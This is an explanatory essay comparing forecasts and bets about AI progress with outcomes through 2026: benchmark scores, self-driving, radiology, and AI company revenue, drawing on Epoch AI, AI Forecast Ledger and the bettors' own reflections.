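People who expected faster AI progress have done much worse in forecasts made outside the betting record. *2025 in AI predictions* assessed nine forecasts of rapid progress by the end of 2025 and found that none came true, though one was close. They included Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human, and a claim that the AI agent Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs within six months. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, less than a year after that deadline.

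The review warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has the same problem, because it tracks the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as correct, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. It credits that forecast to Yudkowsky, although he had thought a medal unlikely. The four that missed were confident predictions by Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

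Hinton's miss is less clear than the others. In 2016 he said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training as radiologists. The AI Forecast Ledger grades him on whether AI displaced radiologists. The number of US radiologists grew by 17 percent from 2014 to 2023, which is good evidence against his career advice but doesn't show how well AI reads scans.

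The bets and the forecasts are compatible, because a bettor needs an opponent to agree on the wording and the date, while someone making a bold claim in an interview doesn't. The faster side won mostly on modest targets, and Barnett later admitted that he had set several of his milestones too low. The record therefore counts against people who thought AI would fail at those targets, but offers little support for the boldest predictions.

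Forecasting surveys allow a better comparison because many people answer the same questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews forecasts by 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, yet the group did not consistently overestimate AI's test scores. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7. They were too optimistic about one programming test and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test, on which they expected 62 percent and AI reached 82.

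### Exams, roads and the economy

The faster side's six wins were all on tasks that a computer can do without a body, such as solving problems and drawing pictures. Its one loss since 2020 was on driving. Similarly, the dishwashing robot and Tesla's self-driving software on Barnett and Besiroglu's list were still unfinished after AI had passed the mathematics and benchmark milestones.

This contrast is plausible but tentative, because it rests on one settled driving bet and the record contains no settled robotics bets. Before 2020, the side betting on faster progress also lost bets on chess, Go and image recognition, none of which required a robot.

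Christiano draws a limited lesson from his loss. In 2016, after 10 to 20 hours of research, he gave self-driving taxis a 60 percent chance, while three people who worked on the technology thought even 50 percent was crazy. He now thinks 30 to 40 percent would have been reasonable, but 10 percent would have been about as bad as his own forecast. He also argues that driving requires an unusual degree of constant vigilance, so it may be a poor guide to jobs such as programming, where people can test and correct their work.

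The economic evidence is mixed. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised the forecast to only about $19 billion. Revenue shows what customers will pay, but it may be a poor measure of how much more work they get done.

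Estimates of that second effect have sometimes been too high. The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025. It had not yet seen a study by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed people down. It thought the speedup had reached, by late 2025, about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

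The difference between exams and driving may be due to how reliable the AI had to be. Barnett and Besiroglu allowed far more mistakes on their written tests than in dishwashing or driving, and Alexander needed only one correct picture out of ten. If a bet had required AI to pass 99.9 percent of exams, the side expecting slower progress might have won that one too.
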